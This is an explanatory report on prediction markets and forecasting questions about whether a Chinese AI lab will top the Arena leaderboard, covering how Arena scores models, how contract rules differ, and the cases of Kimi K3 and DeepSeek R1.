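# Forecasts of whether a Chinese lab will lead frontier AI

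## How the forecasts are made and what the leaderboard measures

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets regularly ask whether a Chinese company will have the best AI model by some date. Most of these questions are settled by the rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. The odds for Chinese companies are currently low. On 13 October 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of that month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). That leaves roughly 3% for all other companies combined, including the Chinese ones.

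Four Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous with its R1 model in January 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi and is backed by Alibaba, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026). Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, makes GLM. All four have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

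### Where the numbers come from

On Metaculus, users enter a probability and can change it whenever they like. The site publishes a community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Users earn points for accuracy but don't stake money. The policy research organisation RAND runs the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER), which also pools individual probabilities, but from a crowd it recruits.

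The other platforms are markets. A Manifold user who thinks 5% is too low buys Yes with play money, which pushes the price up. Polymarket and Kalshi work the same way with real money. In 2025, the brokerage app Robinhood offered a typical contract on whether a Chinese model would reach first place before the end of the year. According to Robinhood's *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?*, each contract paid $1 to holders who were right, holders could sell before the outcome was known, and fees were extra. Yes cost 2 cents at one point, implying a probability of about 2%.

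One Metaculus user who is certain that DeepSeek will win barely moves the median forecast, but the same person with a few thousand dollars can move the price in a small prediction market considerably, at least until somebody bets against them.

### Why a price is only roughly a probability

The percentage on a market's page is often a price at which nobody can trade. For example, one outcome in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a market on a different question that works the same way, showed 18%. Buying Yes cost 21 cents and buying No cost 85. Buying No at 85 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 15, so the 18% was the midpoint between 15 and 21. For unlikely outcomes, the gap between the buying and selling prices can be larger than the probability itself. Another outcome on the page showed 7%, with Yes on sale at 11.1 cents and an implied selling price of 3.2. Contracts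 on Chinese leadership have mostly had low probabilities too, so a difference between 3% and 5% may mean very little.

Few people trade these contracts. Struct's market-data page *will a chinese company have the best ai model by december 31* showed 195 traders and about $25,000 of total volume at one count for Polymarket's contract on a Chinese company having the best model by the end of 2026. Kalshi's contracts on which company will lead the coding table of LiveBench, a benchmark with automatically checkable answers, were also thinly traded. In late August 2026 there were no bids for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Bids for Anthropic were near 60 cents, while a panel of eight forecasters gave it a median probability of 35%. The panel also put 9.5% on a company that Kalshi had not listed, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing,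 so their prices need not add up to 100%.

The cost of tying up money also affects prices. Suppose an event is certain not to happen within the next year, and Yes trades at 2 cents. A trader who buys No at 98 cents earns about 2% over the year, before fees. If a savings account pays 4%, the trade isn't worth making, and nobody has much reason to push the price of Yes below about 4 cents. Prices of year-long contracts on unlikely events therefore tend to overstate the probability somewhat. The effect fades as the deadline approaches, and it is weaker on an exchange that pays interest on open positions.

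### From a vote to a rank

Arena began as a PhD research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A user types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The user votes for the better answer, and the models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking.

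Arena also collects votes by turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models, and it has included these votes in the leaderboard since May 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that they favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimates both biases and subtracts them.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, to all the votes at once. It gives each AI model a single number for strength, chosen so that the differences between the numbers predict the observed wins and losses as well as possible. Arena puts these numbers on the scale that chess ratings use. If model A's score is d points above model B's, the expected share of votes for A is

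1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula uses only the difference between two models' scores, so a score of 1500 can't be interpreted by itself. A model with a 13-point lead is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−13/400)), or about 52%, of its comparisons with the lower-scoring model. With a 39-point lead, it is expected to win about 56%. A model can therefore rank first and still lose about 48 of every 100 comparisons with the runner-up.

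Small leads also take many votes to establish. If two models met only each other, it would take roughly 2,700 votes to distinguish a true 52% win rate from an even split at the usual 95% confidence level, and about 300 for 56%. Arena uses each model's battles against all opponents, so these numbers are only a rough guide. It waits for at least 1,000 votes before listing a model and shows a confidence interval next to each score.

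A model can rank first with a score barely above the second's. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology site, lists the leading model at 1507 points, plus or minus 5, in the first week of September 2026, and the second at 1505, plus or minus 4. By the formula, a two-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of the votes. The intervals overlap almost completely, so on this evidence either model could be better.

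Arena used to let statistically tied models share a rank. It now gives each model its own raw rank, in order of score, and reports the uncertainty separately as a rank spread, which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit lies above its lower limit. A Chinese model could have shared first place under the old system without having the highest score, whereas now it can hold raw rank 1 while being statistically tied with several others. Which of these counts as leading depends on how the forecast question is worded.

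Style control is another setting that can change the ranking. Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings and bullet points, whatever the content. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the leaderboard, began to adjust for this by adding four features to the regression. These measure how the two answers in each pair differ in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates how much each feature affects the votes and excludes that effect from the models' scores. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) found that length mattered far more than the rest, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists, the next largest. With that coefficient, if two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is longer by one unit on the normalised length scale wins about 56% of the votes, the same share it would get from a lead of about 40 points.

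The adjustment moved xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, though the same OpenAI model stayed first. LMSYS acknowledged that the correction is imperfect. Some answers are longer because they contain more careful reasoning, and a regression on past votes can't fully separate the effect of length from that of better reasoning. Style control has since become the default on the text leaderboard, but several of the contracts on Chinese leadership use the scores without it, which visitors to the site have to select.

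### What the votes reward

Even with style control, Arena measures which answers people prefer. Preference overlaps with capability, but a voter may miss a subtle error in a proof, and may well enjoy a friendly tone. In April 2025, for example, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

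The most detailed criticism came out the same month. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million battles and argued that private testing favours large labs. Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under code names. A lab can enter many variants, look at all the scores and release only the winner. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. (Many of the team worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, as they point out themselves.)

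Every measured score is partly luck, and the best of several scores probably benefited from good luck, so on average it overstates the model's strength. The size of this effect is less clear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which can't both describe the same simulation. Their live experiment is better evidence. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different release candidates for a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between.

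Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a lab that can pick the higher score benefits from such errors. Arena made two stronger points. It said the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. It also said that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024. Willison was disappointed by a shorter reply that Arena posted at the time, because it didn't address labs publishing only their best score.

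Eleven points can move a model up several places because scores near the top of the table are close. In the September 2026 ranking, the eighth-place model had 1494 points, and 11 more would have tied it with the second-place model. Even a temporary gain of that size could decide a forecasting question that depends on who is first at a particular moment.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until it collects enough new votes after release. A developer that wants a score before a model's public launch must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. But under *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy in force in October 2026, a developer can still test several variants privately, and Arena still shares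 their results only with that developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants to, for example, three at a time.

How this affects Chinese labs is uncertain. Singh and colleagues found that open-weight models appeared in fewer battles than proprietary ones and that Arena retired them more often. This would have put labs such as DeepSeek at a disadvantage, because developers can use the prompts and votes from their battles to improve their models. Arena disputed the figures, citing a share of 40.9% for open models. That is close to the 38.6% obtained by adding the paper's separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models. Chinese developers can also enter more than one version of a model. Baidu had four dated versions of ERNIE 5.0 added to the text leaderboard between November 2025 and January 2026.

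A more recent rule change could keep some Chinese models off the leaderboard. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required only that a model be generally available to the public. By October, the model had to be available to the "global public". A Chinese lab can meet this requirement by publishing the model's weights, but a closed model available only in China would not qualify, however good it was.

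## How the questions define Chinese leadership

A Chinese model that gets onto the leaderboard must still meet the question's definition of leading. Each question defines which companies count as Chinese, which score or ranking to use, how high the model must come, whether a tie is enough, and whether the lead can occur at any time or must exist on one date. The same model can pass under one set of rules and fail under another, as happened in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first on one of Arena's boards and about ninth on another.

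### Who counts as Chinese

Some questions barely define what counts as Chinese. Polymarket's market on whether a Chinese model would become number one in 2025 required only that a Chinese company own the model. Its contract on the best model by 31 December 2026 listed eleven companies as examples, including Alibaba and MiniMax, and excluded any company without headquarters in China. The full rules for that contract appear on Struct.

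RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model* (2024) used a broader definition, accepting any organisation that was headquartered in mainland China, did most of its language model work there, or was at least 50% owned or controlled from there. If a startup moved its head office to Singapore but kept its researchers in Hangzhou, its model would count under RAND's definition but not under Polymarket's 2026 contract.

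Models built on other models are harder to classify. *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing one of its top products on Moonshot's K2.5. If that product led the leaderboard, an ownership test would count it as American, even though a Chinese lab trained the underlying model. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of training its models on Claude's answers. Even if that is true, a Moonshot model would count as Chinese under Polymarket's and RAND's rules.

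So far this choice has mattered less than the other four, because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all have their headquarters in mainland China.

### Measure, threshold and ties

Polymarket's 2025 market required a Chinese model to have the highest Arena score or tie for it, but didn't specify which Arena board to use or whether to apply style control. Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* gives the same wording for the successor market, which ran until 30 June 2026. The contract for the end of 2026 has much tighter rules. It uses the overall Text Arena score with style control off, and the Chinese model must score strictly higher than every other model. Most of the money went into the two loosely worded markets, with about $338,000 traded in the first and $250,000 in the second.

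Kalshi uses rank instead of score. Under its 2025 contract, which Robinhood also offered, a Chinese model had to be alone in first place in the "Rank (UB)" column, with style control off. UB stands for upper bound. The column came from an old system in which models could share a rank, so a model needed a confidence interval entirely above every other model's to be alone in first place.

Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* gives almost the same rules for Kalshi's 2026 contract, but they mention only "Rank". Arena now orders models by score alone, so if Kalshi goes by the current column, a one-point lead would be enough for first place, and the 2026 contract would be considerably easier to satisfy than the 2025 one. For example, Claude Fable 5's two-point lead in early September 2026 would have given it only a shared first place under the old system.

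Ties in the displayed scores do happen. In the week of 13 to 19 July 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all had 1486 points on Text Arena overall, according to IT之家, though Arena ranked them eighth, ninth and tenth. Polymarket alone has used at least four rules for ties:

- In the 2025 and June 2026 markets, a tie for first counts as Yes.
- In the contract for the end of 2026, a tie counts as No. Read literally, this applies even if both models are Chinese. Kalshi makes an exception for that case.
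- In Accrue's *Best Chinese AI Company end of June?*, a market that compares only Chinese companies, models that share a rank are ordered by their unrounded scores.
- In Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, the company whose name comes first in the alphabet wins. Alibaba would have won a tie against Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Moonshot would have beaten only OpenAI.

RAND set a far lower threshold, a rank of 1, 2 or 3 in the "Overall" category. Tied models shared ranks at the time, so more than three could qualify at once. DeepSeek-R1 qualified in January 2025 by ranking third. If the leaderboard and dates are the same, a model with the strictly highest score also satisfies a rule that accepts ties, and a model that ties for first is also in the top three. A forecaster should therefore consider the top-three rule at least as likely to be met as the tie rule, and the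 tie rule at least as likely to be met as the strict rule.

### Deadlines and snapshots

The Polymarket and Kalshi contracts on a Chinese model reaching first place and RAND's question are deadline questions, meaning that a lead at any time before the closing date is enough. Polymarket's market on the top model at the end of December 2025 was a snapshot question, which depended on the leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 December.

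A deadline question can never be less likely to resolve Yes than a snapshot question with the same measure and final date. Call the final moment T. If a Chinese model leads at T, the snapshot question resolves Yes, and so does the deadline question, because T is one of the moments that count. The deadline question also resolves Yes if a Chinese model leads earlier and then loses the lead. So

P(deadline) = P(snapshot) + P(a Chinese model leads before T but not at T)

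and the last term can't be negative.

The gap between the two probabilities depends on how long leads last. Suppose a Chinese model has a 5% chance of taking the lead each month, independently of the other months, and always loses it before the month ends. The chance that a Chinese model leads at some point during a year is then 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%, while the chance that one leads at the end of the year is at most 5%. If nobody ever took the lead back from a Chinese lab, the two probabilities would be equal.

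Traders can profit if Yes costs less on the deadline question than on the snapshot question. For example, Yes might cost 3 cents on the deadline question and 5 cents on the snapshot question, where No costs 95 cents. A trader who buys the deadline Yes and the snapshot No spends 98 cents. If no Chinese model leads by the deadline, the No pays $1. If one leads at the deadline, the Yes pays $1. If one leads earlier but not at the deadline, both pay $1. The trader makes at least 2 cents before fees.

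This only works if the other rules match, and they often don't. Polymarket's snapshot market for December 2025 used style control, but its deadline market for the same year didn't specify a setting. A Chinese model that led only with style control on would have satisfied the first market, but traders might have disputed whether it satisfied the second.

The contract for the end of 2026 is ambiguous about when the leaderboard is checked. It covers a check "at any point between market creation and December 31", which makes it a deadline question. But under a later sentence, the models are ranked by their scores "at the market's check time", as if there were only one check. Polymarket probably adapted the text from a snapshot market. The deadline reading is more natural, since a single check would make the words "at any point" redundant.

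A question can also require a lead to last. One option in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* is that the market's creator will consider a Chinese model the best coding model for at least a week, based on trying models on their own difficult coding tasks. This avoids the quirks of a public vote, but traders have to predict one person's opinion.

### Questions that don't use a leaderboard

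Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) asked whether a Chinese model would be at the frontier, which is different from being first. The community prediction was 81%, with a range of 65% to 90%. The question opened on 11 January 2024 with almost three years to run, attracted 37 forecasters, and resolved Yes on 15 February.

Metaculus can't have meant anything close to first place, because eight months later RAND still considered it an open question whether a Chinese model would reach the top three on Arena within a year. On Metaculus, the frontier is a group with several members, and forecasters on a related question expected between five and six frontier labs at the end of 2025. A similar question about labs, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), stood at 83% and resolved Yes in May 2024. These two Yes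 resolutions are evidence that Chinese labs had joined the group by early 2024, on Metaculus' definitions, but they have no bearing on whether one would lead it.

A companion question, Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), asked whether any of the frontier models "trained by a Chinese firm" would have used mainly Chinese chips. The community prediction was 71%. This criterion is closer to what many people mean by technological leadership than a leaderboard rank is, since a Chinese lab could take first place on Arena with American chips.

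Other questions are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) asks about companies. In November 2025, its 61 forecasters gave Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. The remaining 26% was for all other developers, so the Chinese ones together had less than that. By October 2026, the question had 98 forecasters. The Information reported that Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, was the favourite in two Manifold markets.

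Questions about countries are less useful than their titles suggest:

- Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* stood at 60% in May 2026. But it resolves Yes if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, so the 60% isn't a probability that China will be first, or that the US will. It also had only three traders.
- Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* gave the United States 38% and China 22% in November 2025, with 24 traders. The winner is the first country or supranational body whose economy grows at an annualised rate above 30% for a quarter because of AI. A country could get there with somebody else's models, and Singapore had 6%.
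- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has* (2025) depended on an official statement. A Chinese minister's formal announcement that DeepSeek had created AGI would have been enough, whether or not experts agreed, but so would an American official's announcement about OpenAI.

China's 22% on the Manifold market is hardly comparable to the low odds on the leaderboard contracts, because the Manifold market runs until 2070 and measures economic growth.

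### Kimi K3 under the different rules

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The same day, it reached first place on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard, where people vote on web pages and other user interfaces built by models. K3's predecessor had ranked 18th there. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* gives K3's score as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By Arena's formula, K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 corresponds to winning about 57% of their comparisons.

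K3 ranked ninth overall on Text Arena in its first week, with 1486 ± 11 points, while Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 7. K3 ranked tenth in Text Arena's coding category, so its lead in coding depended on the leaderboard. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, K3 ranked third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026).

Had all the questions still been open that week, K3 would have fared like this:

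| Question | Required result | Timing | Did K3 meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, number one in 2025 or by June 2026 | Highest Arena score, ties accepted, no board named | Deadline | Not on the text board |
| Polymarket, best model by end of 2026 | Strictly highest score on Text Arena overall, style control off | Deadline | No |
| Kalshi, 2025 | Alone in first place by shared rank, style control off | Deadline | No |
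| Kalshi, 2026 | Alone in first place by rank, style control off | Deadline | No |
| Polymarket, top model at end of December 2025 | Highest text score, style control on, ties settled alphabetically | Snapshot | No |
| RAND, 2024 | Overall rank of 1, 2 or 3 | Deadline | No |

K3 came closest to RAND's threshold. Only three models had confidence intervals entirely above K3's, so K3 would have ranked fourth under the old system of shared ranks.

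These text scores appear to include style control, but several of the contracts use scores without it. Even so, K3 would have had to close a 21-point gap with Fable 5, and later assessments don't show it leading overall.

The Polymarket market's rules left open which Arena board counted, and this could have caused a dispute if the market hadn't closed 16 days before K3 came out. If Moonshot had released the model in June, holders of Yes could have pointed to its 1,679 on an Arena board as the highest score anywhere in these results. Holders of No would have answered that scores from separate boards aren't comparable and that the market meant the main text ranking.

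Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. In the text ranking, K3 had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June. In April, the US government's AI testing centre had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American systems. On this broad reading, exact first place is a poor test of leadership, because a model that performs close to the frontier, costs 40% less and can run on a customer's own machines may be the better choice for many companies, and a gap of weeks gives American labs little protection. O'Brien quoted Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, as saying that K3 might be the biggest release of the year.

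Moonshot said K3 still trailed the strongest proprietary systems overall, according to TechRepublic's *Kimi K3 Beats Claude in Frontend Coding Test*. O'Brien reported that the tech analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response to K3 an overreaction, much like the one to DeepSeek's release in early 2025. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 does real work. RANE noted that the rankings leave out Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had not released publicly. A Chinese lab could therefore lead every public leaderboard while an American lab had a better unreleased model.

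In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts the prediction as correct because a Chinese model, K3, ranked first in front-end coding, but adds that K3 didn't have an overall or sustained lead.

That is hard to reconcile with what the publishers wrote before the grading. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* says "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and requires a result that covers broad capability and survives routine updates of the leaderboard. Only the original sentence, which refers to "a major leaderboard", is loose enough to allow a hit. A "partial" grade, which the publishers gave to five of that year's ten predictions, would have suited this one better.

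Forecasters also run into the opposite problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes traders who predict events correctly but lose their bets on a technicality in the rules. Suppose someone bought Yes on Polymarket's 2026 contract because they expected a Chinese release to shake the industry. They were right about K3, but it didn't win them the bet. Still, the narrow reading is better for a question about who has the best model. Under the broad reading, the question becomes whether Chinese labs are competitive, and hardly anyone disputed that by July 2026.

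K3's lead in front-end coding didn't last either. By the week of 9 to 15 November, the best Chinese model on that leaderboard was Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro, in 12th place, according to IT之家. On the text leaderboard, K3 slipped to 12th in early September and 22nd in the week of 16 to 22 November. IT之家 listed it at 1488 points that week, almost the same score as in July, but newer American models had moved above it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was now first with 1527.

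## How the odds moved around DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Eighteen months before Kimi K3, forecasters also had to distinguish between a Chinese lab getting close to the frontier and one leading it. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 reached third place on Arena by 23 January, and technology shares fell sharply on 27 January. The surviving odds suggest that people changed their minds much more about how close Chinese labs were than about who would be first. But the archived Polymarket prices for DeepSeek begin on 30 January, so they don't cover the ten days after R1's release, when excitement was greatest.

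### What V3 and R1 were

V3 is a mixture-of-experts language model with 671 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so it needs far less computation than an ordinary model of its size.

The design was already several years old. Google used it in 2020, the Mixtral model used it in January 2024, and DeepSeek published its own version that month. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) therefore concludes that V3's architecture, at least, was not a sudden development.

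Most of the innovations were in engineering. A mixture-of-experts model wastes capacity if the router keeps choosing the same few experts. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias, lowering it when the expert was overused and raising it when the expert was underused. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which saves time and memory. DeepSeek said nobody had previously shown this to work at such a scale.

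V3's training cost attracted the most attention. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this cost $5.576 million. The figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, so DeepSeek spent more to develop V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, the chat version performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it trailed both on factual questions in English.

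According to the same report, DeepSeek had improved V3's reasoning by training it on material from a model in its R1 series, so careful readers knew in December that a stronger reasoning model existed.

R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent model of this kind, o1, only in September 2024. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek produced its own. They began with V3's base model and applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked them, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. Each answer then received an advantage

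A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

where r is the answer's own reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. On a question that the model always gets right, all the advantages are zero and it learns nothing. This method needs no human-written reasoning to imitate, and no second large model to estimate how well an answer is going.

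DeepSeek first produced R1-Zero, whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, further training on ordinary writing tasks, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers people would probably like.

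That final round probably mattered most for Arena. It raised R1's score from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard and from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, two tests in which an AI judge estimates human preferences. R1's score on AIME rose from 78.1% to 79.8%.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called R1 a frontier reasoning model and one of the most significant releases since ChatGPT. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. After a day of testing, Axios (2025) found its answers generally on par with ChatGPT's, except that it tended to avoid offending the Chinese government. Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% on 27 January, but that is poor evidence about who investors thought would lead. Nvidia's sales depend on how many chips AI labs need, so a cheap model could worry its shareholders even if it wasn't in the lead.

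### Third place, or a share of first

R1's rank depended on style control. It was third in the overall ranking of 23 January, which RAND used. Guo and colleagues report that on 24 January, with style control on, it tied for first with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206.

One possible reason is the way DeepSeek trained the model that scored R1's helpfulness. DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers in that model's training data similar in length, so R1 had less to gain from padding its answers. Rival models that got more of their votes from length would then have lost more under style control. Nobody seems to have tested this guess.

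The old ranking system also helped new models. It let models share a rank, and a model was ranked lower only if others were clearly better. A new model has few votes and therefore a wide confidence interval, which makes it harder for others to be clearly better. This rule partly explains both R1's third place and its tie for first.

### The RAND crowd

On 7 October 2024, RAND opened a question on whether a Chinese model would rank in Arena's top three within 12 months. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) puts the crowd forecast at about 27% on 31 October and 24% in late November. One participant forecast 4%. The final crowd forecast was 30%, from 88 forecasters who had made 231 forecasts in total. The question closed on 23 January and resolved Yes because of R1.

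Each forecast covered the 12 months after it was made, so one from 31 October 2024 ran to 31 October 2025. With a fixed deadline, the probability would normally fall as time passed without the event happening. That doesn't apply to a rolling window, so the decline from 27% to 24% reflects either a real loss of confidence or a change in who was forecasting.

The rise from 24% to 30% is surprisingly small, given that V3 and R1 both came out in between. This may be partly because forecasts kept counting for about a month, so the final 30% could include some made just before V3's release and many made before R1's. Forecasters who reconsidered the question on 21 January may have given a much higher probability than the crowd as a whole. The two values don't show how much of the rise followed each release.

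The usual way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. For the final forecast it is

(1 − 0.30)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so the crowd would have done better here by saying 50%. Its November forecast of 24% would have scored 0.58, and the participant at 4% would have scored 0.92. Some platforms add the same calculation for No, which doubles these scores. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ranks participants by relative Brier score, which compares each person with the rest of the crowd.

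A bad score on one question doesn't show that the crowd is badly calibrated. A crowd is well calibrated if events to which it gives 30% happen about 30% of the time. It will then score 0.49 on three of every ten such questions and 0.09 on the rest, an average of 0.21. If a rival crowd had said 60%, a Yes would favour the rival by a factor of two, because its forecast made a Yes twice as likely. That is fairly weak evidence. Twenty independent questions at 30% would be more informative. A well-calibrated crowd would see 12 or more of them resolve Yes only about 0.5% of the time, so that result would cast doubt on the crowd's calibration.

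A better criticism is that the crowd was slow to raise its odds. By 20 January DeepSeek had published a strong reasoning model, and a new forecast gave Chinese labs another full year to reach the top three. A probability as low as 30% was hard to defend at that point, and would have been even if R1 had ranked fourth.

### First place on Polymarket

Polymarket's traders were forecasting which model would be top at the end of January, which was much harder. Mousterou (2025), a language-technology researcher, recorded the market's prices on 3 January, eight days after V3's release. Gemini stood at 83%, ChatGPT at 13%, Claude at 2%, Grok at 1% and "Other", which covered every Chinese lab, at 2%. Mousterou thought the market was biased towards the established American companies and that the future leaders were probably in "Other".

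The longer-term odds were less lopsided. About a week into January, Polymarket's market for the end of 2025 had Google at 36%, OpenAI at 33%, xAI at 12% and Anthropic at 10%, according to Manifold's *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025). That left about 9% for everyone else, including Meta and all the Chinese labs.

No record survives of the January market's prices after R1 came out, so it is unclear whether Polymarket listed DeepSeek there by name or how high its price went. For the February market, Polyguana's *Will DeepSeek have the top AI model on February 28?* gives a first price of 5%, on a chart that starts on 30 January. The price was 0.2% a day before the end and 0.05% an hour before. xAI won, and trading on DeepSeek totalled $703,400.

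Polyguana describes No as near-certain in this market throughout, but its archive has only three prices from before the result. DeepSeek could have traded at 15% for an afternoon in early February without the archive recording it.

The 2% and 5% figures are fairly comparable. They date from 28 and 29 days before the markets' respective deciding dates, and both markets were on who would lead on a single day. DeepSeek alone was at 5% after R1, while all the unlisted labs together had been at 2% before it. That is a large relative increase, but it still implied a 95% chance that someone else would lead. With prices this low, some of the difference could also come from the gap between buying and selling prices.

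Traders had good reasons for caution. To win in February, DeepSeek had to overtake the models already ranked above R1 and stay ahead of any that other labs released that month. Traders had been expecting Grok 3 from xAI since early January. xAI released it in February and took first place.

Polymarket also opened several markets in response to R1. In two of them, traders bet on whether a DeepSeek model would have the highest Arena score at any time from 23 January to the end of March in one market, and to the end of June in the other. Both used scores with style control off, so R1's shared first place with style control on didn't count. The March market attracted 523 traders and about $88,000, and its last trades put Yes at 0.1 to 0.3 cents, according to Struct. The June market also ended near zero, but these closing trades don't show what the prices were in late January.

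Two smaller markets compared DeepSeek with OpenAI. In one, traders bet on whether a DeepSeek model would score higher than every OpenAI model by 28 February. Its last trades were below one cent, according to Struct. In the other, they bet on whether o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released at the end of January, would score higher than every DeepSeek model by the same date. Its last Yes trades were at about one cent or less. These prices mean traders were almost certain that R1 would finish the month scoring at least as high as o3-mini but no higher than OpenAI's best model.

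The record is even thinner for DeepSeek's chance of reaching first place at any time in 2025. Accrue's *Will DeepSeek have a #1 AI model this year?* shows $293,000 of trading and a resolution of No, but no opening date or dated prices. One account bought Yes at an average of 21.6 cents, so someone once thought DeepSeek's chances were at least that good, but the purchase could have been in January or in August.

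### A better model and lower odds

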